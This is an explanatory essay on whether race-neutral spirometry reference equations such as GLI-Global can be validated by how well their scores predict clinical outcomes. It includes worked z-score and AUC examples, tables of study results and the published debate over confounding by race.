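# Does predicting clinical outcomes validate a medical model that leaves out race?

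## Lung-function tests, reference equations and the AUC

Doctors use many formulas that turn a patient's measurements into a judgement about health, and some have used the patient's race. Since 2019 medical societies have been reconsidering whether to include race. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, list the formulas that societies have revised to leave it out, including those for lung function, kidney function and cardiovascular risk. To find out whether a revised formula serves patients better or worse than the old one, researchers have often checked how well each version's scores predict death, hospital admission or symptoms. People disagree about whether this check is valid, most explicitly in lung-function testing.

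*Towards a Race-Neutral System of Pulmonary Function Test Results Interpretation* (Baugh, Adegunsoye and colleagues, 2023) describes an invented patient, P. R., a Black firefighter aged 50 and 165 cm tall, who has had a dry cough for four months and is increasingly short of breath. He breathes out 2.26 litres in the first second of a forced breath. GLI-2012, a set of equations that takes race into account, puts this result in the normal range. Its replacement, GLI-Global, leaves race out and puts the same result below normal, which leads his family doctor to send him to a lung specialist. The two sets of equations give different values for how much air a healthy man like P. R. should be able to breathe out in that second, and researchers want to know which is right.

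### From litres to a z-score

Spirometry is a lung-function test in which the patient takes a deep breath and blows it out as hard as possible into a mouthpiece while a machine records the volume. The two readings that matter here are FEV1, the volume blown out in the first second, and FVC, the volume blown out in the whole breath, both in litres.

Lung-function results in litres are hard to compare between people because a taller person has bigger lungs and blows out more air without being any healthier. A blood pressure reading, by contrast, means roughly the same thing in tall and short people. Age and sex also affect lung function. An FEV1 of 3.3 litres is only 69% of what GLI-Global predicts for a 22-year-old man who is 184 cm tall, but it would be slightly more than the prediction for P. R.

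Laboratories deal with this by using a reference equation, a formula that gives the lung function expected of a healthy person of a given age, sex, height and sometimes race. They can then report the patient's result as a percentage of the predicted value, or as a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations the result lies above or below the predicted value. Unlike the percentage, the z-score accounts for how much healthy people vary. By convention, the lower limit of normal is the 5th percentile of the healthy reference population, a z-score of −1.645. One healthy person in twenty therefore falls below the limit, and a result above it does not rule out disease. Current guidelines grade a z-score between −1.645 and −2.5 as mild impairment, between −2.5 and −4 as moderate, and below −4 as severe.

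The Global Lungs Initiative's *Implementing GLI 2012 lung function regression equations* (2015), a note for the makers of spirometers, sets out the arithmetic. It needs three quantities. M is the predicted value. S is the coefficient of variation, which measures how widely healthy people scatter around M, as a fraction of M. L allows for skew, since the scatter may stretch further on one side than on the other. The z-score is then:

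z = ((measured ÷ M)^L − 1) ÷ (L × S)

For a Black man of P. R.'s age and height, the published coefficients give M = 2.84 litres, S = 0.1455 and L = 1.219. His 2.26 litres is 0.796 times M. Raising that ratio to the power 1.219 gives 0.757, and subtracting 1 gives −0.243. Dividing by L × S, which is 0.177, gives a z-score of −1.37. The lower limit, the volume at which z would equal −1.645, is 2.14 litres, so P. R. is 0.12 litres above it.

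The table shows three calculations from the same 2.26 litres. The middle column uses the GLI-2012 coefficients for a White man of the same age and height. The GLI-Global volumes are approximate because they are calculated from the percentage and z-score that Baugh and colleagues give.

| | GLI-2012, Black man | GLI-2012, White man | GLI-Global, any man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted FEV1 | 2.84 L | 3.33 L | about 3.10 L |
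| Lower limit of normal | 2.14 L | 2.59 L | about 2.33 L |
| Percent of predicted | 80% | 68% | 73% |
| z-score | −1.37 | −2.36 | −1.79 |
| Reading | normal | below normal | below normal |

At this age and height, changing the equation reclassifies Black men who blow between 2.14 and 2.33 litres from normal to abnormal, and White men who blow between 2.33 and 2.59 litres from abnormal to normal. Men outside those ranges get different percentages and z-scores but keep the same classification.

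In *Race in pulmonary function test interpretation*, Bhakta (2023) gives the example of a 47-year-old woman with an FEV1 of 2.0 litres. Her result is normal under the African American equation, which has a lower limit of 1.93 litres, but abnormally low under the White one, which has a lower limit of 2.31 litres. This classification can affect whether her doctor orders more tests, whether a surgeon will remove a lung cancer, whether she qualifies for disability payments and whether she may work as a firefighter or diver.

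The argument over race is mostly about the volumes of air a person breathes out, FEV1 and FVC. The choice of equation has much less effect on the ratio of FEV1 to FVC, which doctors use to detect the narrowed airways of asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Both volumes differ between groups by about the same proportion, so the difference largely cancels in the ratio. P. R.'s ratio scores −1.22 on one equation and −1.19 on the other.

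### How race came into the equations and went out again

Physicians were comparing the lungs of Black and White people by the middle of the nineteenth century, some openly to defend slavery. The modern adjustment dates from 1974, when Charles Rossiter and Hans Weill, who had studied Black and White asbestos workers in Louisiana, proposed a correction factor of 1.132 between White and Black reference values. This makes the expected lung volume about 12% lower for a Black worker than for a White worker. They attributed the difference to body build, which would mean that a lower reading in a Black worker was harmless.

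Marciniuk, Becker and colleagues recount in *Effect of Race and Ethnicity on Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* that some Black applicants could not get work in American cotton mills in the 1970s because their lung volumes fell short of the requirement. In response, the federal workplace-safety agency's 1978 cotton dust standard required examiners to multiply the White reference value by 0.85 when testing Black applicants. The agency wanted to avoid "inadvertently fostering discrimination in hiring practices", a phrase that Bhakta, Bime and colleagues (2023) quote from the standard in *Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*. It acknowledged that other data pointed to a difference of 8% rather than 15%.

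The same adjustment can therefore help one person and harm another. A lower expected value helps a healthy Black applicant pass a job screening, but it also makes a sick Black patient more likely to be judged healthy in a clinic.

Clinics were slower to adopt ethnic correction. In a survey of 181 North American laboratories around 1990, 53% applied none. Equations based on a representative sample of the American population followed in 1999, with separate versions by race. In 2005, the American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society began to recommend race-specific equations.

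GLI-2012 extended the approach beyond the United States. The Global Lung Function Initiative, an international group of lung researchers, pooled measurements of healthy non-smokers from 33 countries and derived equations for four groups. According to its *Spirometry* page, the data covered 57,395 White people, 3,545 African Americans, 4,992 North East Asians and 8,255 South East Asians. The formula for M includes race as a single coefficient, which lowers the predicted FEV1 by 15% for African American men and 14% for African American women, close to the old cotton-mill factor. A fifth version, for people of mixed or other origin, averages the four.

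GLI-Global, published online in 2022, uses the same people and the same statistical method, with age, sex and height as the only inputs. In *A race-neutral approach to the interpretation of lung function measurements*, Bowerman, Bhakta and colleagues (2023) weighted each record by the inverse of its group's share of the data, so that the four groups contribute equally. More than three quarters of the records came from White people, so dropping the race term without reweighting would have produced something close to a White equation. On the published counts, one African American record carries about as much weight as sixteen White ones. The predicted values fall between those of the separate equations, and the normal range is wider than in the old averaged version.

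GLI-Global does not take race as an input, but race still shapes the equation. Lovinsky-Desir, in *ATS Statement on the Use of Race and Ethnicity*, describes it as "race-neutral in application, not in construction". Weighting the four groups equally is also a choice, and a different mixture would move the line between normal and abnormal.

In *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues (2023) measured how switching from GLI-2012 to GLI-Global changes scores by recalculating the results of 8,431 Black and White patients at one American medical centre. The FEV1 z-score fell by 0.43 on average among Black patients and rose by 0.38 among White patients. P. R.'s fall of 0.42 is typical. A Black and a White patient with the same score under GLI-2012 would, on average, differ by about 0.8 standard deviations under GLI-Global.

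The American Thoracic Society recommended GLI-Global for all patients in 2023, and the European Respiratory Society endorsed the statement. Bhakta and colleagues report that a majority of the American society's workshop, but not all of it, supported the recommendation, and that participants had significant concerns about unstudied harms, particularly to people whose results lie near a threshold for treatment, work or insurance. The British professional body for lung-function testing followed in August 2025, according to Respiratory Futures' *ARTP race neutral position statement* (2025).

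### Why there is no answer key

Doctors cannot tell which equation is right for P. R. by comparing each prediction with the true value, because they cannot measure that value. Each equation predicts the FEV1 he would have if his lungs were healthy, and he has come to the doctor because they may not be. Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe the prediction as a counterfactual and conclude that nobody can validate a reference equation in the people for whom doctors use it. A test from before the illness would help a great deal, and Baugh and colleagues consider a patient's own trend over time the best single standard, but many patients, including P. R., have no earlier test.

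Developers have traditionally checked a reference equation on a second group of healthy volunteers, whose measurements should centre on the predicted values if the equation is good. This is a reasonable check for a race-specific equation. GLI-Global is known in advance to fail it, because its developers deliberately averaged over groups whose measurements differ. Its predictions will usually be too high for healthy Black volunteers and too low for healthy White ones.

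People who favour GLI-Global can reply that the test is circular. In this field, a "healthy" volunteer is someone who does not smoke and has no respiratory symptoms or diagnosis. Marciniuk and colleagues trace the core of that definition to 1961 and note that it leaves out air quality, nutrition and exposures at work. A woman who grew up beside a motorway may meet the definition even though her lungs never reached their full size. If such histories are more common in one group, that group's average may be lower than what is healthy. Bhakta and colleagues concede that GLI-Global has the same weakness, even though it leaves out race, because it draws on the same volunteers.

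This problem is specific to reference equations, and much of the later argument depends on distinguishing them from risk models. A risk model outputs the probability of a future outcome, such as a heart attack within ten years. If it gives each of 1,000 men a 10% risk, researchers can check the prediction by following them to see whether about 100 have a heart attack. A reference equation gives a volume in litres that nobody will ever observe in a sick patient. The laboratory converts this volume into a z-score, which the doctor acts on.

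That extra step also changes what it means to remove race. GLI-2012 sets lower expected values for Black patients, which removes the average difference in litres from the z-scores, so healthy Black and healthy White people both score about zero on average. GLI-Global uses the same expected values regardless of race, so the difference stays in the z-scores. As Adibi and Sadatsafavi point out, its z-scores correlate with race even though the equation omits it.

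Researchers have no independent standard for checking these equations, so they have turned to outcome validation, which judges an equation by how well its scores predict later or concurrent clinical outcomes. They reason that a low score should indicate unhealthy lungs, and that people with unhealthy lungs should cough more, go into hospital more often and die sooner. Baugh and colleagues' cases follow this pattern. P. R. is found to have stage 3 sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, in his lungs, and he improves on treatment. GLI-Global seems to have flagged him correctly, whereas GLI-2012 would have missed him.

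But the same article also describes A. G., a 22-year-old Black man who has never smoked and wants to become a firefighter. His FEV1 is 77% of the predicted value under GLI-2012 and 69% under GLI-Global. The fire service's guideline says it should be above 70%, so under GLI-Global his job offer is put on hold. A specialist then finds no lung disease, and A. G. is free to start work. By the standard that favoured GLI-Global in the first case, it gave a false alarm in this one. Both men are fictional, so neither case is evidence for either equation. Real cases would also favour different equations, so researchers need a way to count correct and incorrect predictions across thousands of people.

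### The AUC, counted by hand

The usual summary of how well a score predicts an outcome is the AUC (area under the curve), also known as the C statistic. It is the probability that a random person with the outcome has a worse score than a random person without it. For lung function, a worse score is a lower one.

Suppose five patients take the test and two of them die within ten years. The two who died had z-scores of −2.4 and −1.0, and the three survivors had −1.6, −0.3 and +0.5. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor makes six pairs, and a pair is in the right order if the patient who died had the lower score. The patient at −2.4 scored lower than all three survivors, which gives three correct pairs. The patient at −1.0 scored lower than the survivors at −0.3 and +0.5 but higher than the one at −1.6, which gives two more. Five of the six pairs are correct, so the AUC is 5/6, or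 0.83. A tie would count as half a correct pair. Scores unrelated to death would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and the AUC would be 1.0 if every patient who died had scored lower than every survivor.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Subtracting 0.4 from all five leaves it at 0.83, even though the survivor at −1.6 moves to −2.0, below the lower limit of normal. The AUC contains no information about where that limit lies, and P. R.'s case depended on that limit. Researchers comparing GLI-2012 and GLI-Global have generally found similar AUCs.

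A high AUC also doesn't show why the scores and the deaths are associated. A confounder, which is a variable related to both the score and the outcome, can make the two look more or less closely linked than they are. Age, for example, would confound a ranking by raw litres of air blown out. Old people blow out less air than young adults and are more likely to die in the next ten years, so the ranking would predict death fairly well even in a population with no lung disease. Sex has the opposite effect. Men blow out more air than women of the same age and tend to die younger, so a ranking by litres that ignored sex would make the link between small volumes and death look weaker than it is.

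Reference equations take age, sex and height out of the score for this reason among others. Whether they should also take out race is contested. Black Americans have, on average, both a lower FEV1 and a higher death rate than White Americans. GLI-2012 removes the FEV1 difference from the z-scores, and GLI-Global keeps it. If GLI-Global's scores then predict death with a higher AUC, they may reflect real lung damage that a race-specific equation counts as normal. But the AUC would also rise if the scores predicted death by carrying information about race, which is linked to death through poverty, poorer medical care and other routes that do not involve the lungs.

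## The view that clinical outcomes are the right test

Several of the researchers who ran these comparisons believe that a reference equation should be judged by how well it predicts outcomes, and that fit to healthy volunteers is not enough. Elmaleh-Sachs and twelve co-authors make this case in a letter, *Reply by Elmaleh-Sachs et al. to Townsend and Cowl* (2022). They are answering critics who include Miller, Graham and Thompson, who objected in *Race/Ethnicity and Reference Equations for Spirometry* (2022) that most of the gap in death rates between Black and White Americans is unrelated to lung function.

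The argument starts from the difference between precision and accuracy. A bathroom scale that reads 3 kg too high every morning is precise but not accurate. According to Elmaleh-Sachs and colleagues, the traditional check on a reference equation measures only precision, or how tightly healthy volunteers cluster around the predicted value. Race-specific equations do well on it because giving each group its own average narrows the scatter. But a tight cluster doesn't show that the value in the middle is healthy. To find that out, they argue, researchers need a "gold standard such as incident clinical events", meaning hospital admissions and deaths that happen after the test.

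This argument also puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep race in the model. A race term may hide disease in Black patients, so it should bring some measurable benefit, such as better prediction. If race-specific scores predict illness no better than race-neutral ones, the case for keeping race is weak, even if nobody has shown that race-neutral scores are better.

### The comparison with blood pressure

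Elmaleh-Sachs and colleagues support the argument by imagining that doctors treated blood pressure the way they treat lung function. They used data on 1,156 White and 848 Black participants in the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), which has followed adults in six American communities since the early 2000s. None of these participants had ever smoked or been diagnosed with cardiovascular disease. The average systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, was 124 mm Hg in the White group and 132 in the Black group. The researchers then calculated a separate upper limit of normal for each group, as lung-function guidelines did at the time, and got 162 for White participants and 174 for Black participants.

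Elmaleh-Sachs and colleagues use 140 as the threshold for diagnosing and treating hypertension. Among participants with hypertension by that standard, race-based limits would classify 75% of White participants and 84% of Black participants as normal. A Black patient with a reading of 170 would go home without treatment. They argue that doctors should not accept race-based limits for lungs because nobody would accept them for blood pressure.

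R. Graham Barr, the senior author of the group's main study, makes the same point in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Study Questions Widely Used Race-Based Formula to Define Lung Disease*. The inventor of the spirometer measured a sample of people once and took the normal range from the results, which Barr calls "a fine and innovative approach in the 1840s". Researchers have since set the thresholds for diabetes, high cholesterol and hypertension from long-term studies or clinical trials.

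The analogy is a good argument against race-based limits, but a better one against percentiles. Most of the missed hypertension comes from setting each group's limit so high that very few apparently healthy people exceed it. A single limit for everybody, between 162 and 174, would still miss most people with hypertension. GLI-Global sets this kind of limit, since it leaves out race but keeps the 5th percentile. Anyone who accepts the analogy in full should want a lung-function threshold derived from outcomes, and the letter ends with a call for one.

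The blood-pressure threshold also rests on a different kind of evidence. Trials have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes and heart attacks, which gives doctors a reason to start treatment at one number rather than another. Comparing two lung-function equations by their C statistics gives doctors no reason to choose a particular threshold, because the C statistic depends only on the order of the scores.

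### No harm, better prediction and validity

People who cite outcome studies in favour of race-neutral equations may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that removing race does not make predictions worse. A stronger one is that it improves them. The strongest is that good prediction makes the race-neutral equation valid, meaning it gives the right expected value for a healthy person or puts the lower limit in the right place.

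It is easy to slide from claiming that accuracy will not suffer to claiming that it will improve. For example, Patient Care Online's *The Need to Embrace Race-Neutral Spirometry Equations, With Nicole Ramsey, MD, PhD* advises, in its summary line, a switch to GLI-Global "to improve clinical equity and accuracy".

The claims need different evidence. A study supports "no harm" if its confidence interval excludes any loss that would matter. It supports "better prediction" if the whole interval lies on the side of zero that favors the race-neutral equation. A C statistic cannot support validity without a further argument about what a reference equation is for.

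### The MESA Lung Study

The group's main study followed 3,344 MESA participants with an average age of 65, of whom 36% were White, 25% Black, 23% Hispanic and 17% Asian. They took a spirometry test between 2004 and 2006, and the researchers tracked them through 2019, for a median of 11.6 years. Over that time, 547 participants died of any cause, and 181 had a respiratory event, which the researchers defined as a hospital admission or death with chronic lower respiratory disease as a cause or contributor.

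The researchers scored each participant twice. The race-based score came from GLI-2012, which has no equation for Hispanic participants, so the researchers used the White equation for them. The race-neutral score came from the version of GLI-2012 for people of mixed or other origin, because GLI-Global did not exist yet. They calculated Harrell's C statistic, a form of the AUC for people followed for different lengths of time. It counts only pairs of participants in which it is clear who had the event first.

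The table gives the results for percent-predicted values. Elmaleh-Sachs (2022), in *Race/ethnicity and spirometry reference equations*, presented the C statistics to a New York City health department coalition. A positive difference favours the race-neutral equation. (The published study subtracts the other way round, so its differences are negative.)

| Outcome | Measure | C, race-based | C, race-neutral | Difference (95% interval) |
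|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory event | FEV1 | 0.71 | 0.72 | +0.005 (−0.003 to 0.013) |
| Respiratory event | FVC | 0.61 | 0.62 | +0.008 (0.0006 to 0.016) |
| Death from any cause | FEV1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | +0.002 (−0.003 to 0.008) |
| Death from any cause | FVC | 0.53 | 0.54 | +0.004 (−0.001 to 0.009) |

A difference of 0.005 means that the race-neutral equation puts five more pairs in every thousand in the right order. The largest loss within any of the four intervals is 0.003, or three pairs in a thousand, so this is good evidence that removing race did no harm. The evidence for an improvement is weak, because only one interval excludes zero, and only narrowly. The study's conclusion is only that race-based equations showed no advantage.

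The C statistics for death are also close to chance. One likely reason is that percent-predicted values take age out of the score, and age strongly predicts who dies first among older adults.

Miller, Graham and Thompson had criticised the use of percent-predicted values, so Elmaleh-Sachs and colleagues repeated the analysis with z-scores and reported the covariates. The z-score was the only predictor in the models for the whole cohort, so anything associated with both low scores and death, including race itself, could raise the C statistic. In these models, the race-neutral equation's advantage in C statistic when using FVC was 0.02 for respiratory events (interval −0.0003 to 0.04) and 0.01 for death (0.002 to 0.02).

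A second set of models covered 1,317 participants aged 65 and over on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. These models adjusted for body mass index, education, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, hypertension and medication for those two conditions. The list does not include income, age or race. None of the four differences was larger than 0.001 in either direction.

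The advantage for FVC disappeared after adjustment. This would happen if the advantage had come from social circumstances rather than the lungs, but it could also be chance, since the second group was less than half the size of the first. Either way, the adjusted result is weak evidence because it describes the whole model rather than the lung-function score alone. The C statistic for death was 0.65 with either FEV1 or FVC, whichever equation was used. The covariates probably accounted for most of the model's predictive accuracy, so changing the equation could have little effect.

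Classifications changed much more than the C statistics did. Under the race-based equations, 18% of Black participants and 17% of White participants had an FEV1 below 80% of the predicted value. Under the race-neutral equation, 33% of Black participants and 11% of White participants did.

### Do equal scores carry equal risk?

McCormack, Balasubramanian and colleagues also compared the equations by asking whether a Black person and a White person with the same score have the same chance of dying. Statisticians call this condition sufficiency, and a high C statistic does not guarantee it. A score could rank patients well overall while a z-score of −1 carried a much higher risk in one group than in the other.

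The researchers examined later deaths among 12,770 Black and White participants in NHANES III, a national health survey of Americans conducted from 1988 to 1994. When they scored participants with the race-specific equations, Black participants had worse survival than White participants at the same FEV1 z-score. When they used the averaged GLI-2012 equation for everyone, the two groups had similar mortality at a given score.

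Elmaleh-Sachs reviews two other analyses with similar results. Gaffney and colleagues followed 9,034 Black and White adults, of whom 3,064 died. Race did not predict death after they accounted for FVC scores calculated with the White equation for everyone, but it did when they used race-specific equations. Burney and Hooper found that Black and White people with the same FVC in litres had similar mortality after adjustment for age, sex and height.

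Symptoms show a similar pattern. Baugh, Shiboski and colleagues, in *Reconsidering the Utility of Race-Specific Lung Function Prediction Equations*, studied 2,652 current and former smokers who had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or were at risk of it. The relationship between FEV1 and respiratory symptoms differed between Black and White participants under race-specific equations, but was the same for both groups without a race adjustment. Results from a single equation for everybody also better matched scores on two symptom questionnaires and the distance people could walk in six minutes.

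These studies are stronger evidence of better prediction than the MESA comparison is. A doctor who reads a z-score of −1.8 wants to know what it means for the patient, and under GLI-2012 the same score seems to have meant something worse for Black patients than for White patients.

These studies do not show which race-neutral equation is right, though. McCormack and colleagues used an average of four groups, Gaffney and colleagues used the White equation, and Burney and Hooper used litres, yet all of them found similar mortality. Baugh, Shiboski and colleagues found an improvement with both the White equation and the averaged one. This is because any single equation applied to everyone gives the same score to two people with the same age, sex, height and volume of air. If those two people also have the same risk, every such equation will pass the test.

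The choice of equation still matters for P. R., the firefighter with the cough, because his predicted volume is almost a quarter of a litre higher with the White equation than with GLI-Global. The mortality studies are a reason to leave race out of his score, but they can't show how much air he should be able to blow out.

McCormack and colleagues describe their analysis "as a means of reexamining how we define normal", and write that they do not contend that race should be ignored. They worry that an equation that treats the lower average lung function of Black Americans as normal may hide the health consequences of that lower function. They concede that death from any cause is an imperfect outcome, but point out that poor lung function is linked to death from cardiovascular disease as well as respiratory disease. If so, a death from a heart attack may be relevant to a lung test. But the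 link doesn't show that poor lung function caused the death, since smoking, for example, damages both the heart and the lungs.

### Eleven outcomes in 369,077 people

The largest comparison, published in 2024, tested GLI-Global itself against GLI-2012 in 369,077 people. The data came from MESA, two rounds of NHANES, the UK Biobank (a large group of British volunteers) and the registry of Americans waiting for a lung transplant. For each outcome, the researchers reported results for whichever z-score (FEV1, FVC or their ratio) predicted it best. Positive differences again favour the race-neutral equation.

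| Outcome | Measure | C, GLI-2012 | C, GLI-Global | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness on exertion | FEV1 | 0.634 | 0.632 | −0.002 (−0.009 to 0.004) |
| Activity limited by wheezing | FEV1 | 0.685 | 0.689 | +0.005 (−0.008 to 0.017) |
| Activity limited by any lung or breathing trouble | FEV1 | 0.737 | 0.746 | +0.009 (−0.008 to 0.025) |
| Medical visit for wheezing in past year | FEV1 | 0.676 | 0.676 | −0.001 (−0.013 to 0.012) |
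| Overnight hospital stay in past year | FEV1 | 0.573 | 0.584 | +0.011 (0.001 to 0.021) |
| New asthma within 10 years | Ratio | 0.587 | 0.588 | +0.001 (−0.002 to 0.003) |
| New COPD within 10 years | Ratio | 0.786 | 0.792 | +0.005 (0.002 to 0.008) |
| Death from chronic lung disease within 30 years | Ratio | 0.838 | 0.833 | −0.004 (−0.037 to 0.013) |
| Death from any cause within 10 years | FEV1 | 0.620 | 0.620 | −0.001 (−0.022 to 0.022) |
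| Death on transplant waiting list within 45 days | FVC | 0.573 | 0.564 | −0.008 (−0.013 to −0.003) |
| Death on transplant waiting list within 365 days | FVC | 0.573 | 0.568 | −0.005 (−0.011 to 0.001) |

All the differences lie between −0.008 and 0.011, although the same switch could change the diagnosis of impaired breathing for 12.5 million Americans. Three of the eleven intervals exclude zero. GLI-Global did better for hospital stays and new COPD, and GLI-2012 did better for death within 45 days on the transplant list. These results are broadly what we would expect if removing race had little effect on prediction. They don't consistently support the claim that GLI-Global predicts better.

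Some of the rows are weaker evidence than the size of the study suggests. We can learn little about race from the three that use the ratio of FEV1 to FVC, because the choice of equation hardly affects the ratio. Two of those three come from the UK Biobank, where 95% of participants were White. The five outcomes from the more recent NHANES round are symptoms people already had, or care they had already received, when they took the test, so they show that the scores are associated with poor health but not that they predict it. The largest gain for GLI-Global is among these five, for overnight hospital stays, which may have had nothing to do with the lungs. For death from any cause, the interval is wide enough to include a loss or a gain of 22 pairs in a thousand.

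### Children with and without asthma

Studies of children have since added outcomes more directly related to the lungs than death is. In *Comparison of Race-Neutral versus Race-Specific Spirometry Equations for Evaluation of Child Asthma*, Non, Li and colleagues (2025) pooled data on 8,719 children aged 5 to 12, with and without asthma, from 27 American cohorts. They tested how strongly z-scores from each set of equations were associated with an asthma diagnosis, emergency visits and hospital admissions.

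Lower FEV1 scores were associated with more asthma under both sets of equations. GLI-Global gave Black children lower scores and raised the proportion with a low FEV1 by 14%. It also made asthma outcomes at a given FEV1 score more uniform across racial and ethnic groups, consistent with the mortality findings in adults. The researchers saw "no advantage to race-specific equations". *Black Children May Benefit from Race-Neutral Assessments for Asthma Diagnosis, Study Finds*, a plain-language summary by Non and Gern, adds that the choice of equation made little apparent difference to the results for emergency visits and hospital stays. The study therefore supports the view that leaving out race does no harm and, for FEV1, improves the match between scores and outcomes across groups.

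One of its results gives a reason to doubt that unequal outcomes show an equation is faulty. At the same score for the FEV1/FVC ratio, Black and Hispanic children had more asthma diagnoses and emergency visits than White children. The two sets of equations give Black children almost the same ratio scores, so a race adjustment can't explain that gap. Something else must be contributing, such as air quality, access to treatment or the way doctors diagnose asthma. The same causes could also contribute to the gap in the FEV1 results, which GLI-Global happens to narrow.

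Chang, Burkle and colleagues (2025), in *Race-Specific and Race-Neutral Equations for Lung Function and Asthma Diagnosis*, studied 1,533 children. Among Black children with asthma or asthma symptoms, the race-neutral equation identified reduced lung function in two to four times as many as the race-specific equation did. Doctors would want to test these children further. But any equation that lowers the scores of all Black children will flag more of them, whether they are ill or well.

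A smaller study, *Race-specific spirometry equations may overestimate asthma control in Black children and adolescents*, reports both sides of that trade-off. It included 100 Black children, 54 of whom had poorly controlled asthma according to a symptom questionnaire. The race-specific equation put 20% of those 54 below 80% of predicted FEV1, and GLI-Global put 40% of them there. Among the children whose asthma was controlled, the proportion below 80% rose from 13% to 33%. GLI-Global therefore correctly flagged about 11 more children and wrongly flagged about 9 more. Under either equation, the proportion flagged was 7 percentage points higher among children with poorly controlled asthma, so at this threshold GLI-Global found more of them without distinguishing them any better from the others. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a child with poorly controlled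 asthma than to flag one whose asthma is controlled.

### From prediction to validity

None of these results shows directly that GLI-Global gives the right expected volume. To argue that the equation is valid because its scores predict outcomes, one also needs a premise about what the test is for. McCormack and colleagues say the goal of measuring lung function is to quantify health and the probability of disease. If that is the goal, an equation serves its purpose when a given score means the same risk for everybody, and it matters less whether healthy volunteers in each group match its predictions on average.

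The premise is reasonable for P. R., whose doctor wants to know whether he is ill. It is harder to apply to A. G., the healthy applicant to the fire service, who needs to know whether he can do the job safely. Elmaleh-Sachs and colleagues were responding to a concern, raised in a letter, that race-neutral equations would shut Black workers out of jobs. They accept that this could happen, but reply that calling a high-risk person normal and letting him work in a hazardous place may raise his risk further. They assume that a low race-neutral score does mark a worker as high-risk.

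Others who favour race-neutral equations are less sure. In a letter printed after McCormack and colleagues' reply, Baugh, Thakur and Woodruff consider cotton workers whose lung function is normal for their own ethnic group but low by a single standard for all groups. They write that these workers may face a special risk from cotton dust or the same risk as others, and that lung function may not be a meaningful guide to the risk. They say that current knowledge is not enough to decide between these possibilities, but they still recommend equations that combine several groups.

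If a good score is defined by its link to risk, any change to an equation that strengthens that link counts as an improvement, whether or not the change involves race. This holds even if the change moves the expected volumes further from what healthy people can exhale.

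## The view that outcome accuracy misleads when a variable is left out

A lung-function score can predict death better without measuring the lungs better. Lung-function specialists Martin Miller, Brian Graham and Bruce Thompson raised this objection to the studies by McCormack and Elmaleh-Sachs in a 2022 letter, *Race/Ethnicity and Reference Equations for Spirometry*. They agree that race is a social and political category and that medicine has to get rid of racial bias. But they object that both studies try to remove that bias by redefining normal lung function, and they consider a closer match with mortality a poor reason for the new definition.

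### The 2022 exchange over mortality

Black participants in NHANES III, the survey that McCormack and colleagues used, were younger on average than White participants but had a higher age-adjusted death rate. Miller, Graham and Thompson argue that the great majority of this difference is unrelated to lung function. They point to a different mix of diseases and to worse access to medical care, which adjusting for income and education does not capture. Chronic lower respiratory disease, the category that includes asthma and COPD, causes 3.3% of deaths among Black Americans and 6.4% among White Americans.

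Switching to an averaged equation lowers the scores of Black participants and raises those of White participants. Because Black participants die earlier on average, the scores then track mortality more closely. This would happen even if the lungs played no part in the difference in death rates. According to Miller, McCormack and colleagues then use the closer match to justify the equation that produced it.

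Suppose, for example, that the death rate in both groups rises by 30% for every standard deviation that the FEV1 score falls, and that Black patients die at a 23% higher rate than White patients with the same race-specific score, for reasons unrelated to their lungs. Now suppose a new equation lowers every Black patient's score by 0.8 standard deviations relative to White patients' scores, which is about the shift that Moffett and colleagues measured for GLI-Global. A fall of 0.8 standard deviations goes with a death rate 1.3^0.8 = 1.23 times as high, so Black and White patients with the same new score die at the same rate, even though the excess deaths had nothing to do with the lungs.

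The figures would be the same if damaged lungs had caused all the excess deaths. The equal mortality at equal scores that McCormack, Gaffney and others found with race-neutral scoring is therefore compatible with both explanations. A doctor can still use this finding to make a prognosis, but she can't learn from it whether the lungs are the reason for that prognosis.

Miller, Graham and Thompson also redrew McCormack's graph of FEV1 scores to show percentages of each group instead of numbers of people. With race-specific equations, the Black and White curves look much alike. With the averaged equation they move apart, and the general White population, including smokers and people who are ill, seems to have better lungs than the healthy White volunteers whose data were used to derive the equations. They call this "highly improbable". The comparison is a little unfair, because a White person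 who scores above zero on an averaged equation is only above an average of four groups. But it shows that a White patient can lose some lung function and still look normal. In their letter, they note that McCormack and colleagues had acknowledged this risk, along with the opposite risk of overdiagnosis in Black patients.

The letter extends the objection to Elmaleh-Sachs's study, which it wrongly describes as using NHANES III data, and adds that neither study showed any benefit to individual patients. It ends by warning that if low lung function seems to explain why Black Americans die earlier, researchers will find it harder to see the true causes.

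McCormack and colleagues (2022) respond in *Reply by McCormack et al. to Townsend and Cowl* that poor lung function is linked to death from cardiovascular disease, the leading cause of death in the United States. On this view, Miller is wrong to treat only respiratory deaths as relevant. They add that Elmaleh-Sachs and others found similar results for events that involve the lungs.

The MESA results provide a test of the second point. If the confounding Miller describes fully explained the race-neutral equation's advantage, lowering Black participants' scores should have made respiratory events harder to predict. The percentages in his letter imply that Black Americans die of chronic lung disease less often than White Americans, since their overall death rate would have to be nearly twice as high for the two groups to die of it equally often, and the real gap is much smaller. Yet the equation's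 advantage in MESA was slightly larger for respiratory events than for death from any cause, with both FEV1 and FVC. This is only weak evidence against Miller, because the differences were tiny and many of the events may have been hospital admissions, which depend partly on access to care.

The reply also disputes Miller's use of "geographic ancestry" for what race-specific equations capture. The Black data in GLI-2012 came only from American studies that asked people their race, and the White category runs from northern Africa and the Middle East to Australia. Neither GLI-2012 nor NHANES includes genetic data. These facts are a good reason to doubt that the old categories measure ancestry, but they don't answer the argument about mortality. That argument requires only that people in one category die earlier for other reasons, so it would hold even if the categories had no biological value.

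### How leaving out race can strengthen the link

Adibi and Sadatsafavi extend the objection to any variable that developers exclude from a reference equation on grounds of fairness. An equation without race leaves the average difference between racial groups in the score, so the score also carries information about other factors associated with race. If those factors lead to earlier death or more hospital admissions, the score's association with these outcomes may be "spuriously strong", and its accuracy in predicting them becomes a misleading guide to whether the equation is valid.

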